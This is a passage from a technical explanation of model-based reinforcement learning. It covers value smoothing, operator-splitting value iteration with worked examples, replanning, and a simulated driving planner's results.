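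Ensembles may also help for reasons unrelated to measuring uncertainty. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, ran MBPO on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, with several kinds of model. An ensemble of seven networks that predict distributions gave much better policies than a single network that predicts one next state, although their average prediction errors were similar. The main difference was that the value function trained on the ensemble's varied predictions changed much less steeply from one state to the next.

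A smooth value function makes small model errors less harmful. If the values change by at most L per unit of distance, a predicted state that is off by e changes the Bellman target by at most γLe. In the Humanoid runs, the model's Bellman updates were much closer to the real ones when the value function was smoother.

The researchers tested this explanation by returning to a single model and smoothing the value function directly. One method limited how steeply the network's output could change anywhere. Another looked for the small change to each state that altered its value most, then trained the network to keep the value stable under that change. With these additions, a single model outperformed the ensembles on five simulated control tasks and needed less computation.

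Those agents kept collecting real data, so the result is about small errors in fairly familiar situations. Smoothing can't do much for an untried action with very different possible outcomes. In stay-or-jump, a value function that made the odds of a jump unimportant would have to give G and the pit nearly the same value, which would be wrong. A single model also has no other models to compare it with, so disagreement can't be used as a warning.

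### Operator splitting

Pessimistic planning is meant to limit the damage from the model's errors without correcting them. *Operator Splitting Value Iteration* (Rakhsha, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead removes the errors' effect on the fixed point. Its method assumes that the planner can sometimes use the real transition probabilities, or samples from them, but should do so as rarely as possible.

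For a policy π that takes action a in state s, the true Bellman equation is V(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). Subtracting the model's expected next value from both sides gives

V(s) − γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) = r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of { P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) } V(s′)

The algorithm puts its previous estimate, V_{k−1}, on the right and solves for a new one, V_k, on the left. This amounts to evaluating the policy entirely inside the model, but with a corrected reward:

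r̄ₖ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of { P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) } V_{k−1}(s′)

The extra term has the opposite sign to the one in the altered reward r̃ derived earlier, so it cancels the effect of the wrong transitions.

At a fixed point, V_k and V_{k−1} are the same table, so the two terms that contain P̂ cancel. This leaves the true Bellman equation, whose only solution is V^π. Even an arbitrarily wrong model therefore does not change the fixed point.

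A wrong model can still prevent the algorithm from reaching it. Let ε be the largest total of |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| over next states, which is twice the misplaced probability δ. The error of one estimate feeds into the next through the correction, and planning in the model can multiply it by up to 1/(1−γ). Each round therefore multiplies the worst-case error by at most

γε/(1−γ)

Convergence is guaranteed if this is below 1. At γ = 0.9, ε must be below about 0.11, so the model can misplace at most about 5.6% of the probability. If ε is below 1 − γ, the guaranteed rate is faster than that of ordinary value iteration.

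This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the policy "jump" in stay-or-jump, ε is 1.6 and the factor is 14.4, far above the limit. Yet starting from a table of zeros, the method finds the true values in two rounds:

1. The corrected reward equals the original one, so the result is the model's own values: 8.1 for S, 10 for G and 0 for the pit.
2. The corrected reward for jumping is 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.9) × 10 = −7.2, so the value of S becomes 8.1 − 7.2 = 0.9.

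The model is wrong only about what happens in S. The correction there uses the values of G and the pit, which are correct after the first round, so the error cannot feed back into itself.

Errors in the value estimates can grow with each round of correction when the agent keeps returning to states where the model is wrong. Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 per step and state B gives 0. In reality the agent switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step, but in the model it never switches. At γ = 0.9, the error grows by a factor of 1.8 each round. The true value of A is about 6.8, but the successive estimates are 10, 1, 17.2 and so on, with ever larger swings. In this example, a factor below 1 is necessary as well as sufficient for convergence, so the method converges only if the real switching probability is below 0.056.

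Rakhsha and colleagues extend the method to control by finding the best policy for the corrected reward in each round. In stay-or-jump, this also takes two rounds, after which jumping is worth 0.9 and staying is worth 5. On a six-by-six grid with deliberately distorted models, the method reached the optimal policy faster than ordinary value iteration, while planning in the model alone gave a worse policy.

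### Real transitions for the correction

An agent that doesn't know P has to estimate the correction from experience. In OS-Dyna, the learning version of the algorithm, a real transition from s to s′ under action a gives the sample

r(s,a) + γV(s′) − γ × (the model's expected value of the next state)

and the corrected reward for that state and action moves part of the way towards it. In stay-or-jump, a jump that ends in the pit gives a sample of −8.1, and one that reaches G gives 0.9. With the true p of 0.1, they average −7.2, as they should.

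If the log contains no jumps, OS-Dyna's corrected reward for jumping would stay at its initial value of 0. The agent would keep valuing jumping at 8.1 and would jump. OS-Dyna has the right fixed point because its update uses real transitions, so the guarantee covers only the states and actions for which the agent keeps collecting them. In the experiment where OS-Dyna outperformed both Dyna and Q-learning, states and actions were sampled uniformly at random, so the data covered all of them.

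For recorded actions, the correction is most useful when the model can't represent the true dynamics, however much data it has. The agent then needs to learn only one number per state and action, the error in the expected value, instead of a whole distribution. Rakhsha and colleagues tested this only with tables and left large neural networks for later work. A network would also extend the correction to untried actions, but there it would be as much of a guess as the model's own predictions.

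In 2024, Rakhsha and other co-authors proposed a method that corrects the model's predictions instead of the reward. It picks the distribution closest to the model's prediction among those that give the right expected values for a chosen set of functions. If G were worth 10 and the pit 0, and the agent knew that the expected value after a jump was 1, the method would change p from 0.9 to 0.1. The resulting algorithms can also converge to the true values with a wrong model, but they too need real transitions to estimate the expected values.

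### Replanning after every step

Decision-time planners use real data more simply. They execute the first action of a plan, observe the resulting state, and plan again. This corrects the next plan's starting state but does not change the model.

Replanning stops some errors from accumulating. Suppose a car drifts one centimetre to the left at every step and its model doesn't include this drift. A fixed plan of 50 steps would leave the car half a metre off course. If it replans at every step and can steer back to the centre each time, it stays about a centimetre off.

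But replanning doesn't improve the planner's fixed point. If the planner solves the model fully each time, the agent follows the model's best policy, which has the same real value as before. In stay-or-jump, the agent jumps, observes that it is in the pit and replans, but no plan can help it there. Replanning works best when mistakes are small and reversible.

### SAFER: learning from its own driving

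*SAFER* (Qu, Huang et al., 2026) combines frequent replanning with a model that learns from the results. The planner drives a car in the CARLA simulator. Every tenth of a second, it compares possible action sequences for the next 1.6 seconds and executes the first action of its plan.

Logs of good driving contain few mistakes, so Qu and colleagues produced mistakes on purpose. Their 22 million recorded steps include actions by partly trained drivers, random disturbances, scripted errors such as late braking, and more than 30,000 collisions. An expert program labelled every state with the action it would have taken and the state's value.

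The planner subtracts a penalty for the predicted probability of a collision, whereas MOPO's penalty depends on uncertainty. A collision predictor can be wrong with high confidence about a manoeuvre absent from its training data.

The system then drove for a million steps, or about 28 hours, and kept training on both old data and data from its own driving. Qu and colleagues tested each version on 76 routes with three random seeds. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation, so a perfect score is 1.

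| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert, no planning | 0.647 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planning without the collision penalty | 0.620 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Planning with the penalty | 0.702 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Own driving updates only the dynamics | 0.719 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Own driving also updates reward and risk predictions | 0.768 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
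| Retrained with more pedestrian encounters | 0.801 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

Planning by itself didn't improve on imitation, but adding the collision penalty helped significantly. Updating the dynamics alone brought no further significant gain. The driving score rose significantly only when the predictions of reward and collision risk were updated too, which suggests that these had become unreliable in the situations the system's own driving led to. The extra pedestrian data made driving safer, but the car got stuck more often, and the gain in driving score wasn't significant.

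The benefit of online learning depended on where the car had driven. The score rose by 0.07 on the 50 routes in the four training towns. It rose by 0.16 on ten held-out routes in one of those towns, although ten routes are too few to be conclusive. It didn't rise in two towns without training data. Other agents have also improved with trajectories they collected themselves. Training on planner-made trajectories helped a gradient-based planner in one maze task but not in others.

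Qu and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain what such data can fix. The planner's loss is at most the sum of the model's errors on the plan the planner chooses and on the plan that is really best. The argument is much the same as for the earlier bound on the loss from acting on a model.

An agent that learns from its own actions gets data on the plan it chooses, but it may never try the best plan if the model underestimates that plan, as happens when hallucinated values are too low. Pessimism makes this more likely because it lowers the value of everything unfamiliar. In stay-or-jump, a penalised agent would never jump, so it would never learn that p was really 0.9.

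A single trial would be informative, because a jump is nine times as likely to reach G if p is 0.9 as if p is 0.1. But if p is 0.1, the trial loses 4.1 on average and usually ends in the pit. SAFER avoids crashes on the road by having its drivers crash in a simulator, so its model learns the simulator's transition probabilities, which may differ from those of real traffic.
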